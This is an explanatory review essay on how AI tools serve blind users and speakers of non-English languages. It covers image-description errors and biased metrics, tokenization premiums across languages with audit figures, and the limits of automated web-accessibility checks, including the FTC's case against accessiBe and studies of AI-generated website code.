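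| Caption | Right product? | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "a can of sliced peaches on a kitchen counter" | No | 59.7 |
| "sliced pears in a can" | Yes | 0 |

The correct caption scores zero because it shares no sequence of three or four words with the reference. The example is invented, but a respondent in Garg and colleagues' survey, whose husband is allergic to peaches, used an app that confused these two fruits.

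The people who judge whether a scoring method works are usually sighted. Kapur and Kreiss (2024), in *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users' Image Description Preferences*, found that scores based on reference descriptions match sighted people's ratings more closely than those of blind and low-vision people. A developer who uses such a score to choose between two systems may therefore pick the one that sighted people prefer.

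Some newer metrics need no reference, such as CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how closely a description matches an image. But *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022) points out that such metrics don't account for why the image is there. A photograph of an architect on a bridge needs different descriptions in an article about the architect and an article about bridges, yet CLIPScore would give a description the same score in both.

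CLIPScore also inherits CLIP's biases. Blind people often describe objects by how they feel, for instance as plastic rather than yellow. Massiceti and colleagues found that adding an object's colour to its name raised the average CLIPScore from 24.07 to 25.20, while adding its material instead lowered it to 23.88. The differences are small, but a metric for blind users should not score a description lower for correctly naming an object's material.

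Researchers also default to sighted judges for practical reasons. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* had only 16 blind and low-vision participants, and it explains that the websites researchers use to recruit large numbers of people are inaccessible to blind workers.

The same difficulty affects attempts to design a better metric. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) first asked six blind and low-vision people to rate descriptions of streets. The participants wanted a short overview followed by details, with distances in metres or steps instead of vague warnings to watch out for cars. The team then had 25 sighted people rate a much larger set of descriptions using criteria based on this feedback.

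This is a sensible way to check facts, since a sighted person can see whether the car is on the left, but a weaker way to find out which description would help someone walk past the car. Blind people's preferences also vary. The participants in Kim and colleagues' study wanted different amounts of detail, and in *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* (2025), they did not consistently prefer GPT-4o's descriptions to those of other models.

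*VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve blind users, uses an AI judge to check for 11 problems instead of measuring similarity. These include giving a definite answer to a question about a blurry image and adding irrelevant text that forces the user to listen longer. Such problems are much closer to what users complain about. But Garg and colleagues used human judges because AI judges can be too lenient about small errors, such as calling Coke Zero "Diet Coke", and a blind shopper often needs to know the difference.

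### Harm and independence

In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 61 of the 290 blind and low-vision users (21%) said that a mistake in an AI description had hurt them or made their life harder, compared with 9% of sighted users. One participant asked how to use a topical medication that came in a tube, and the AI replied, "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Another would have made serious mistakes on a tax form if a human had not checked the AI's reading of it.

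Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind users suffer more harm because they can't check the image and often use AI for more important tasks. Half of the blind and low-vision users also relied on it daily, compared with 9% of sighted users, which gave it more chances to go wrong. The survey therefore shows that more blind users have experienced harm, but not that each description is more likely to harm them.

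Blind users probably miss many mistakes in image descriptions. Disabled users of image descriptions rated them as more accurate than nondisabled users did, while disabled users of captions rated them as less accurate than nondisabled users did. Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Quagmire*, the foundation's main report on the survey, think this is because disabled people can detect errors in captions more easily than errors in image descriptions. The two groups may also use different apps for different purposes, so the ratings alone don't prove this explanation. But Garg and colleagues cite an experiment in which blind participants noticed only half of an app's mistakes in identifying food.

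*Misfitting With AI* (2024) describes how blind users check an app's answers by experimenting with it, comparing them with another device's, using their other senses or asking a sighted person. A user can tell by touch that a tube doesn't contain tablets, for instance. But touch doesn't help with two similar pill bottles, and more than half of Garg and colleagues' respondents rarely or never asked a sighted person to check a product description.

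Despite these errors, many blind people value the apps because they no longer have to ask someone for help. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 56% would mostly or almost always use only AI when personal privacy mattered most, often because they would be embarrassed to discuss the subject with someone. When safety was the concern, most leaned towards human help. Participants in Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study rated their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5, up from 2.76 in the team's earlier study.

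AI can also describe things that nobody would otherwise describe. In *CANVAS*, Nagarajan (2026) produced 150 short audio descriptions of artworks for a total of $5.10, but did not test whether they were accurate or useful to blind listeners. To judge the apps fairly, researchers would have to compare the apps' mistakes with those of sighted helpers, and count the labels that would go unread because no helper was available.

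About 60% of the users in the foundation's survey would prefer AI to a human for reading sensitive information if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. If the tool shared the images with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users would still choose it.

### Better photographs or better models

App makers have mostly tried to help users take better photographs. Seeing AI beeps to help the user get an object or barcode into view, and Be My AI may suggest taking a new picture. Garg and colleagues' respondents were divided about both. Of those who commented on the beeps, 14 were positive and 27 were negative or had mixed feelings. Of those who commented on Be My AI's advice, 26 were positive and 21 were negative or had mixed feelings. Only six of the 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they knew what was wrong when an app rejected a photograph. One respondent wrote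 that many blind people "have been blind since birth, and how to deal with photos completely escapes us".

Garg and colleagues want developers to include realistic flaws in training and test data from the start, rather than rely on users to take clear pictures. They suggest, for example, training a model on pairs of clear and blurred photographs of the same product. Developers can easily create such pairs by blurring clear photographs, but they would still need real pairs to check that the training works. Garg and colleagues also suggest having software reconstruct the missing parts of a picture before the model describes it. This seems riskier for labels, because software that completes a partly visible brand name may produce the wrong name.

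Sighted people could identify the photographs in Garg and colleagues' test, so the burden of handling photographs like these should fall mainly on the model. A blind person should not have to keep retaking a picture that a sighted stranger could understand. Judging models on such pictures would also be fairer than rejecting the pictures as bad.

No model can read an expiry date on the far side of a tin, however. When a photograph doesn't show the information they need, blind users ask for better guidance. One participant in the foundation's survey wanted instructions such as "move the camera left or right", and a phone that turned on its own flashlight when the room was too dark. Respondents to Garg and colleagues' survey wanted this help while they were aiming the camera, because Be My AI commented only after they had taken the picture.

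## Tokenizers that make some languages cost more

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Companies usually charge developers by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. Many tokenizers produce far more tokens for Bengali or Amharic than for the same text in English, so people who write in those languages pay more and can fit less text into the model at once.

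The intended users here are people to whom a company offers a model as multilingual. OpenAI announced GPT-4o in *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) and promised "significant improvement on text in non-English languages", so someone who writes to the model in Telugu is using it as advertised.

### How a tokenizer learns its vocabulary

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which began as a way of compressing data. It starts with single characters, finds a pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a collection of text, and merges the pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size, often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens in recent models. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, illustrate this with the phrase "she shakes shoes". In the table, a dot marks each space:

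| Pair merged | Result | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | s h e · s h a k e s · s h o e s | 16 |
| s + h | sh e · sh a k e s · sh o e s | 13 |
| · + sh | sh e ·sh a k e s ·sh o e s | 11 |
| e + s | sh e ·sh a k es ·sh o es | 9 |

The finished tokenizer applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new text. Strings that were common in the original collection become single tokens, while rare ones stay split into several. If the collection is mostly English, most of the merges will reduce the number of tokens in English text.

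Many tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, because the 256 possible bytes are enough to represent every writing system. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) calls this approach the de facto standard. But an English letter takes one byte and a Hindi letter takes three. "It's nice to meet you" takes 21 bytes, while the Hindi equivalent, "आपसे मिलकर अच्छा लगा", takes 54. Hindi therefore needs more merges, which combine bytes into longer tokens, to reach the same number of tokens as English, but it usually gets fewer.

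OpenAI used a short greeting to demonstrate GPT-4o's new tokenizer. GPT-4's tokenizer split the greeting into 27 tokens in English and 90 in Hindi. GPT-4o's split it into 24 in English and 31 in Hindi.

### The tokenization premium

The tokenization premium is the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number its English equivalent needs:

premium = tokens in the language / tokens in English

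For the Hindi greeting, it fell from 90/27, or 3.3, to 31/24, or 1.3.

In a language with a premium of 4.5, a text that takes 10,000 tokens in English takes 45,000 and, at the same price per token, costs 4.5 times as much to process. Less text also fits in the model's context window, which is the number of tokens it can handle at once, including the conversation so far. A window of 128,000 tokens holds the equivalent of only about 28,400 English tokens. Answers take about 4.5 times as long to appear, since the model produces them token by token.

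Even a small token premium can matter in a long conversation, because many apps resend the whole history to the model at every turn. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) simulated this for French, assuming it needs 1.41 times as many tokens as English. Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro once a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. The French conversation passed that threshold at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those points, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

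*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) and a study by Ahia and colleagues provided the first measurements of the premium in commercial models. Petrov and colleagues found that GPT-4's tokenizer used about 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English and 2.6 times as many for Bulgarian. Across all the tokenizers they tested, the premium reached about 15 times. Ahia and colleagues studied 22 languages and found that some with their own scripts, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many tokens as English. Speakers of the languages that cost most also tended to be the least able to afford the service.

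### Audits from 2026

Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, took 120 short texts that help beginners fix errors in the programming language Python, and had them translated into five languages. They then counted tokens with three tokenizers:

| Language | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.44 | 1.70 | 3.86 |
| Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 4.44 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 4.86 | 5.20 |
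| Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 6.57 |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.18 | 3.33 |

Yoruba had the highest premium with GPT-4o's tokenizer, although it uses Latin script. Roy and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary poorly covers Yoruba's tone marks and the dots under some of its letters. The Bengali and Hindi results are more reliable because speakers with technical knowledge reviewed those translations. The other three languages had machine translations that the team checked only for obvious faults.

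Anyone can download Qwen2.5 and Mistral and run them offline. A school with a poor internet connection might choose one to avoid paying for every request, but it would then have to process almost three times as many tokens as with GPT-4o for the same Bengali text.

Other audits used more general texts. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, ran nine tokenizers on 2,009 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of professional translations, in 25 combinations of Indian language and script. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, covered 20 African languages, mainly with FLORES sentences. They give these premiums for GPT-4o's tokenizer:

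| Audit | Text | Bengali | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Python help | 1.56 | 2.37 |
| Arimbur and colleagues | FLORES | 1.72 | – |
| Câmara | Declaration of Human Rights | 1.69 | 3.14 |
| Somide | FLORES | – | 1.85 |

The Bengali results are close. The Python texts probably have the lowest premium because the translators kept error names such as "TypeError" in English, as Bengali programmers do. In the longer Python texts that were at least 75% Bengali script, the premium was 1.79 instead of 1.50.

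The worst results are for languages that few audits include. Arimbur and colleagues found that GPT-4o's tokenizer has a premium of 5.01 for Odia and 13.72 for Santali in its own script, Ol Chiki. Widely spoken European languages don't reach parity either. Serval counted 31% to 58% more tokens for French than for English across seven current tokenizers.

Several of these auditors have a commercial interest. Arimbur and colleagues, Câmara and Serval are developing their own tokenizers, so they benefit if existing ones look bad. But most of the tokenizers and texts are public, and anyone can repeat the counts.

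### Why the figures differ

The three premiums for Yoruba differ partly because of the texts and partly because Somide uses another formula. It compares tokens per word instead of total tokens:

Somide's premium = (total tokens in the language / total tokens in English) × (words in English / words in the language)

The two formulas agree only if both languages use the same number of words. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes why languages often don't. In Eastern Canadian Inuktitut, for example, a single word can mean "They wanted to catch a walrus". A language with long, dense words will have many tokens per word even if its texts aren't longer overall.

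Somide reports a premium of 7.36 for Amharic. Churchill and Skiena compared tokens per sentence, using the same tokenizer on sentences from the same collection, and got 5.91. Somide estimates that an Amharic customer service assistant would cost $1.35 million a year, against $183,000 in English. The Amharic figure is therefore probably about a quarter too high. For a language that uses more words than English, Somide's method would give an estimate that is too low.

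How a file stores accents can also affect the token count. Câmara reports a premium of 3.56 for Vietnamese with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but Churchill and Skiena found only 1.50. Computers can store an accented letter as one character or as a letter followed by separate marks, which usually takes more tokens. Serval and Somide converted all their texts to the single-character form, while Câmara does not mention doing so. Qwen2.5's tokenizer makes this conversion itself, and Câmara's premium for Vietnamese with that tokenizer was only 1.47, so the higher figure is probably due to how the file stored accents rather than to the language.

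A suspiciously low token count can mean that the tokenizer has discarded text. Some older tokenizers replace anything they don't recognise with a single "unknown" token. Câmara found that Tucano, a Brazilian model, lost up to half of the text in some scripts this way, and left those results out. Google's T5 was most likely discarding Chinese text too. Churchill and Skiena report that it needs only 0.29 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English, and suppose that its vocabulary includes many Chinese characters, but their own breakdown lists only ten three-byte characters, and three bytes is the usual length of a Chinese character.

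The premium also depends on how many tokens a tokenizer uses for English. Anthropic's latest tokenizer has a lower premium for French than Qwen3's, at 1.45 against 1.56. But it split Serval's English texts into about 84,000 tokens, while the other current tokenizers used 52,000 to 54,000. A French speaker choosing between companies would need to compare the price of a whole document, because neither the premium nor the price per token shows which company is cheaper.

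### Why the default persists

Developers fix the vocabulary before they train a model. During training, the model learns a separate list of numbers for each token, so anyone who later changes the vocabulary has to retrain at least that part of the model, and keeping the old vocabulary is much easier. Developers also borrow vocabularies for new models. Churchill and Skiena note that the vocabularies of Meta's Llama 3 and the research model OLMo 2 are both based on GPT-4's.

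The effect is clearest when a company adapts an existing model for a particular country. Sarvam AI builds models for Indian languages, but based one of them, Sarvam-M, on a model from the French company Mistral. Arimbur and colleagues found that the two models had identical token counts, and therefore the same premium of 12.93 for Odia. Sarvam's 30B model, which has a different vocabulary, has a premium of 1.43 for Odia.

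Adding tokens to a finished model has had limited success so far. Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokenizer, which lowered the French premium only from 1.56 to 1.43. Churchill and Skiena gave a small Llama model new tokens for characters it had been splitting in 12 languages. Encouragingly, the model's internal signals often stayed similar, but the researchers did not test whether its answers were as good.

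### What users pay

Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly cost of a customer support bot that handles 100,000 chats, using list prices from November 2026. The figures are in thousands of rupees:

| Model | English | Marathi | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 102.8 | 283.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.4 | 17.1 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.8 | 20.4 | 37.9 |
| Sarvam 105B | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

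Falling prices can outweigh the premium. An Odia bot on GPT-5 mini costs less than an English one on GPT-4o. But the Odia bot still costs five times as much as an English one on the same model, and lower prices don't let more text fit into the context window. The premium can also change which model is cheaper. DeepSeek Flash costs less than GPT-5 mini in English but more in Marathi, so a developer building a Marathi bot who compared only English costs would choose the more expensive model.

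These estimates are for an imaginary business and don't include the quality of the answers. They are also based on conversations held entirely in the local language. Many bots begin every chat with long English instructions, which would narrow the gap.

Users can sometimes avoid the premium by writing their language in Latin letters. Arimbur and colleagues compared texts in 12 South Asian languages with versions in Latin letters. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin versions needed only 25% to 53% as many tokens, which gave people a financial reason to abandon their own script. GPT-4o's tokenizer has mostly removed that reason, since the two versions now cost about the same for ten of the 12 languages.

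### Whether accuracy suffers

A higher token count directly raises costs and reduces usable context. It is harder to establish whether it also makes answers worse. A model might learn less from words split into fragments, but languages that need more tokens also tend to have little training text, which could also make answers worse.

*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on multiple-choice questions in five subjects and 16 African languages. Accuracy fell as the number of tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject. The trend was statistically significant in 24 of them, and in 12 after a correction for multiple tests. In the steepest case, each extra token per word was associated with an accuracy drop of 18.5 percentage points.

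The result of 50 out of 50 is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the comparisons use the same languages. Lundin and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate the tokenizer's effect from that of scarce training data.

Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between the premium and GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages. The model got 59% of answers right in Amharic, which had a premium of 7.36, but only 37% in Wolof, which had a low premium of 1.52. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since none of Lundin and colleagues' five results for GPT-4o remained significant after the correction. Fifteen languages are also too few to rule out a modest effect.

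DeepSeek V3 and R1 share a tokenizer, but R1 reasons step by step before answering. In Lundin and colleagues' tests, V3 averaged 54.0% in the African languages and R1 averaged 67.1%. Their English scores were almost equal, at 88.4% and 90.0%. The accuracy gap between English and the African languages was therefore about a third smaller for R1, which shows that developers can narrow it without changing the tokenizer.

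A high premium can also reduce accuracy by using up the context window. Ahia and colleagues found that ChatGPT usually did better when the prompt included worked examples. But in 2023 it could handle only 4,096 tokens, which left no room for even one example with most of the Telugu and Amharic articles in a summarising test. Current windows are many times larger, so this now matters mainly for long documents and conversations.

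The best way to isolate the tokenizer's effect is to train models that differ only in their tokenizer. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025) did this in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* to test their own fairer tokenizer.

### Sharing out the vocabulary

Foroutan and colleagues changed how byte-pair encoding chooses each merge. Their method finds the language that currently needs the most tokens for the same content, then merges the most frequent pair in that language's text. In a test with 30 languages, the Gini coefficient of token counts for the same content fell from 0.064 to 0.007, where 0 would mean that every language needs the same number of tokens. Overall, the tokenizer compressed text as well as the ordinary one did.

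The team then trained models with 3 billion parameters on the ordinary tokenizer and on two compromise versions, which make half of their merges in the usual way. With one compromise version, scores rose in 14 of 22 languages and fell in six, mostly by less than the margin of error. This suggests that fairer tokenizers do no great harm, but it is weak evidence on whether they help. The models were small, and some scored close to chance. In Bengali, the model with the ordinary tokenizer scored 24.95%, when guessing would give 25%. The method also needs some parallel text in each language and does not protect languages that the developers leave out.

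A larger vocabulary is the more common remedy. GPT-4o's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, twice as many as GPT-4's, and Arimbur and colleagues found that the premium for Bengali fell from 5.90 to 1.72, while the premium for Santali rose from 12.76 to 13.72. Somide found a similar pattern in newer models. Google's Gemma 4, with 262,000 tokens, cut the premium for Amharic to 2.47 but left the premium for N'Ko, a West African script, at 8.73. Qwen3 reduced the N'Ko premium to 5.96 with only 152,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary therefore helps only the languages that developers give some of the extra tokens, and every added token makes the model larger.

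If the vocabulary size stays the same, improving a tokenizer for one language can make it worse for others. Serval's tokenizer for French and English needed 11.5% fewer tokens for French than Mistral's did, but 30% to 38% more for Spanish and German. A language may not need a large share of the training text to benefit, though. In another Serval experiment, raising the proportion of French from nothing to a quarter reduced the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Going from a quarter to three-quarters saved only another 2.3% of French tokens and added 3.8% to English. That experiment covered just two languages, while a commercial tokenizer has to handle dozens, as well as computer code.

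Equal shares would not fully remove the premium. Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on a single one of 97 languages, and compared those with the same vocabulary size and amount of training text. Some languages still needed many more tokens than others. One reason is that most tokenizers never merge across a space, which puts languages with many short words at a disadvantage. Allowing such merges reduced both the differences between languages and the number of tokens overall. Choosing a different vocabulary size for each language also helped.

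Some researchers have dropped learned vocabularies and built models that read single characters or bytes. Reading bytes makes sequences longer, as *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) says, but the paper is wrong that it also removes the disparity between languages. Arnett and colleagues point out that the same content takes 3.51 times as many bytes in Burmese as in English, and 3.94 times as many in Shan, another language of Myanmar. Shan would still gain from a switch to bytes, because its premium with GPT-4o's tokenizer is 8.10. Hindi would probably lose, because its premium with that tokenizer is 1.57 on the FLORES sentences, while "It's nice to meet you" takes 2.6 times as many bytes in Hindi as in English.

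## Automated web accessibility and the limits of machine checks

Web accessibility is the practice of building websites that disabled people can use. Unlike sign language translation or image description, it has a formal standard written for disabled people, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Software can test only some of the WCAG requirements. Human testers have to check the others, which takes time and money, so website owners and researchers often rely on the software. A website can pass these automatic tests and still be unusable for a blind visitor.

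### Screen readers and the guidelines

Many blind people browse the web with a screen reader, a program that reads pages aloud. It works from a page's code, not its appearance. If a developer makes a line of text big and bold without marking it as a heading, sighted visitors see a heading, but the screen reader treats it as ordinary text. A picture needs alternative text (alt text), a written description in the code. Menus and forms also have to work with a keyboard, because many blind people and people with limited movement don't use a mouse.

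The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* against the software company accessiBe is a clear introduction to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The guidelines consist of testable requirements called success criteria, at three levels. Level A covers the basics, such as making everything work with a keyboard. Level AA, the usual target, adds requirements that most developers can still meet. Level AAA is the strictest, and some content can't meet all of its criteria. A website conforms to level AA only if every element satisfies every relevant criterion at levels A and AA, so a single unlabelled button is enough to fail.

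### What a checker can test

An automated checker applies fixed rules to a page's code. This works well for colour contrast, which WCAG defines as

contrast = (*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05)

where *L*₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker one, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black text on a white background has a contrast of 21, and text of ordinary size needs at least 4.5 for level AA. A computer can usually calculate this for every word on a page.

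Alt text is harder to check, because it has to convey the same information as the picture. Suppose that an online shop has a photograph of a blue raincoat, and the checker tests only whether the developer has dealt with the description:

| Alt text | Result of the check | What a blind visitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Nothing useful |
| Deliberately empty | Pass | Nothing, because the screen reader skips the picture |
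| "image" | Pass | That there is a picture |
| "red umbrella" | Pass | Something false |
| "blue raincoat with a hood" | Pass | What the shop is selling |

An empty description passes because it is the correct way to mark a picture as decoration. A checker could also flag words like "image". In a 2024 scan of a million home pages, the accessibility organisation WebAIM found that 14.6% of images with alt text had questionable or repetitive descriptions of this sort. But such a rule would not catch the red umbrella. An AI model that analyses the picture might, though AI image description also makes mistakes.

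*CodeA11y* (Mowar, Peng et al., 2025) cites research showing that automated tools often detect fewer than half of WCAG violations and also report some that don't exist. The FTC notes that experts, including the publisher of WCAG, say no automated tool alone can determine whether a website meets the guidelines.

*This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) reports that WebAIM's yearly automated scan found detectable WCAG failures on 95.9% of the top million home pages in 2026, up from 94.8% in 2025 but down from 97.8% in 2019. The average number of detected errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1 in a year, which WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) calls a significant setback. But the 2024 results were almost the same as those for 2026, so the longer trend looks more like stagnation than decline. Pages with no detected errors may still be inaccessible.

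### A plug-in that promised compliance

accessiBe, founded in Israel in 2018, sells accessWidget, a plug-in that changes how a page behaves during a visit without permanently altering the website's code. Developers call such products overlays. The company advertised that one line of code would immediately satisfy 30% of WCAG's requirements, and that AI would deal with the other 70% within 48 hours. After that, the software would scan the website every day and fix anything new. The standard plan cost $490 a year. For a restaurant owner who couldn't afford a specialist, this must have been an attractive offer.

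In January 2025, the FTC announced a complaint and a proposed settlement. It alleged that accessiBe's claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated, because manual testing had found barriers on websites that used the plug-in:

| Page element | Examples of failures the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| Images | Missing or meaningless descriptions; "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" or "gluten-free item" for pictures of steak |
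| Menus and tabs | A screen reader announced the dessert tab as selected while the page listed appetizers |
| Buttons and ratings | A five-star rating read out as a "previous" button |
| Forms | Keyboard users trapped in a search box or unable to choose a mortgage term |
| Headings and tables | Incorrect headings; cells read out without their column or row headers |
| Pop-ups and messages | No announcement that a pop-up had opened or that an item was in the shopping cart |
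| Recordings and PDF files | Inadequate captions or transcripts; inaccessible documents |

The wrong image descriptions are especially telling, since a check for the presence of alt text would have passed them.

The FTC did not report how many websites the testers examined or what share failed, so its examples can't show how often the plug-in went wrong. Its best evidence of a widespread problem came from accessiBe's own testers, who, according to the FTC, had found errors on nearly all the websites with accessWidget that they tested by hand.

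The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had paid for articles that looked like independent reviews. One publication received $1,900 for a review. It disclosed the partnership only after readers complained, and then only in small print at the end.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* became final on April 21, 2025, after a 3–0 vote. accessiBe had to pay $1 million. It may no longer claim that its automated products can make any website WCAG-compliant, or keep it compliant as the content changes, unless it has reliable evidence. Before customers pay, it must tell them that the plug-in does not repair pages on other companies' domains, such as an outside booking service. The order lasts at least 20 years. accessiBe neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

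The case was about misleading marketing, so the order does not ban the plug-in or require accessiBe to repair anyone's website. The $1 million may go towards refunds for the businesses that bought accessWidget, but none of it goes to blind people who couldn't order a meal from those businesses.

### Whether overlays harm screen reader users

There is less evidence on harm than on marketing. Replying to public comments, the FTC (2025) thanked the National Federation of the Blind for supporting the case. Another commenter, the accessibility company Accessible Web, was concerned that such products can add barriers and delay better repairs, though it works in the same market and so has an interest in the outcome. Roselli (2025), in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, points to tools and guides for blocking accessiBe's overlay. These suggest that some visitors find a website easier to use without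 the overlay, but they don't show how many.

Intopia's *Assistive Technology Survey Results 2025 Fact Sheet* (2026) covers 218 people in Australia and New Zealand, most of them disabled. Of the screen reader users among them, 98% encountered accessibility barriers. This figure does not separate websites with overlays from those without. To find out whether overlays help, researchers would have to ask screen reader users to do the same tasks on the same websites with the overlay switched on and off.

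### Comparing code by people and AI

AI models now write much of the code that screen readers depend on. *Human or LLM?* (Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues, 2025), an early comparison, tested whether models write more accessible code than people. It used ten active open-source websites, including those of the Django and PostgreSQL projects. A model summarised sections of the existing code, and a separate copy rewrote the code from the summaries alone, with instructions that did not mention accessibility.

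The researchers then ran two checkers on the original and rewritten pages. They calculated the percentage of elements with violations among those that could have had them:

| Code | IBM's checker | QualWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 42.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 34.8% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o, told to follow accessibility guidelines | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, told to follow accessibility guidelines | 37.2% | 12.1% |
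| GPT-4o, with feedback on specific violations | 29.2% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, with feedback on specific violations | 30.0% | 10.7% |

Both models did better than people on average. As measured by IBM's checker, GPT-4o reduced contrast violations by almost half and alt text problems by more than 70%. It also labelled form fields better.

The models did worse than people on ARIA, a set of code attributes that tell a screen reader what an unusual control is and what it does. Telling the models to follow accessibility guidelines made their results slightly worse, partly because they added ARIA attributes that conflicted with the rest of the code. Feedback on specific violations worked better, though GPT-4o showed no improvement when measured with QualWeb.

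The averages make the models' lead look more secure than it is. GPT-4o beat the human code on only six of the ten websites, and more than half of its average improvement on IBM's checker came from one of them. The improvement in alt text is also hard to interpret, because the models worked from written summaries of code. They may have written plausible descriptions of pictures they had not been given, and neither checker could test whether those descriptions were accurate. The contrast result is more convincing because a computer can measure contrast directly.

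### Helping novices without telling them

To study how people use an AI coding assistant, Mowar and colleagues first asked 16 developers with no accessibility training to edit copies of two websites, BBC News and Kubernetes. Each developer worked on one website with GitHub Copilot and on the other without it. The tasks required accessible code, but the instructions didn't say so.

Copilot made no statistically significant difference to accessibility, and no participant asked it for accessible code. Some pasted in its code and left an image description empty, although Copilot had told them to fill it in. Automated checkers treated the images with empty descriptions as decoration, so they did not flag them.

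The team then built CodeA11y, an extension that instructs Copilot to write accessible code by default. It also passes on errors from the checker axe and reminds developers to finish incomplete code. Twenty other novices tried both CodeA11y and ordinary Copilot, again without knowing the purpose of the study. The researchers graded the results by hand as unacceptable, average or good, apparently counted as 0, 1 and 2:

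| Task | Copilot | CodeA11y |
|---|---|---|
| Form labels | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Button contrast | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Image descriptions | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Link descriptions | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The first three improvements were statistically significant, although the results for contrast and image descriptions were borderline. Only about ten people did each task with each tool. Participants found CodeA11y about as easy to use as Copilot. Only four of the 20 mentioned accessibility when the researchers asked whether they had come across any new coding practices. Developers can therefore write better code without first learning about accessibility, which is encouraging because decades of guidelines and training have not persuaded most of them to learn.

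Image descriptions require human judgment, and they were still the part of the job most likely to go wrong because many participants ignored or closed the reminders. Nobody using CodeA11y left the descriptions empty, but half of the participants wrote uninformative ones. An uninformative description can pass an automated check and still be no more useful to a blind visitor than an empty one.

### Websites built entirely by AI

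Coding agents go further than assistants by building a whole website from a written request. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, November 2026) reports on 90 such websites, each a course catalogue, a meal planner or a travel journal with charts. Three agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) built them using four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, from requests that did not mention accessibility.

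A script clicked through each website as a visitor would, and three accessibility tools (axe-core, IBM's checker and QualWeb) examined the pages along the way. This was more demanding than scanning a home page, because many errors appear only after someone opens a menu or fills in a form.

All 90 websites had accessibility violations, averaging 80 faulty elements each. All of them had text with too little contrast, and 58 had controls whose name or function was not properly available to a screen reader. Yet 80 of the 90 passed every test of whether their features worked. The agents' reasoning mentioned accessibility in almost half of the cases where the researchers could read it, but no agent ran an accessibility check. Giving the models more time to reason made no significant difference.

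This does not contradict the finding that models handle contrast better than people, since Huq and colleagues had no human-written websites for comparison. The average of 80 faulty elements also does not show that agents do worse than the typical home page, which had 56 errors, because WebAIM used a single checker and looked at one page per website.

Huq and colleagues also gave each website a score:

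score = 100 × (1 − (*VP* + *CB*) / 2)

*VP* is the share of elements with violations, and *CB* is the share of testable WCAG criteria that the website violates at least once. The average score was 88.3. Suppose that a shop has 200 elements and its only fault is a "Pay" button that doesn't work with a keyboard. If the checkers cover 25 criteria, then *VP* is 1/200, *CB* is 1/25 and the score is 97.75. That is higher than any of the 90 websites scored, but many blind customers couldn't buy anything.

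Three blind people then tried one website of each type, and a second version whose agent had received accessibility instructions. Their experience did not match the checkers' counts:

| Website | Faulty elements found by checkers | Problems reported by each tester | Problems after accessibility instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 10, 7, 5 | 9, 5, 6 |
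| Travel journal | 25 | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |

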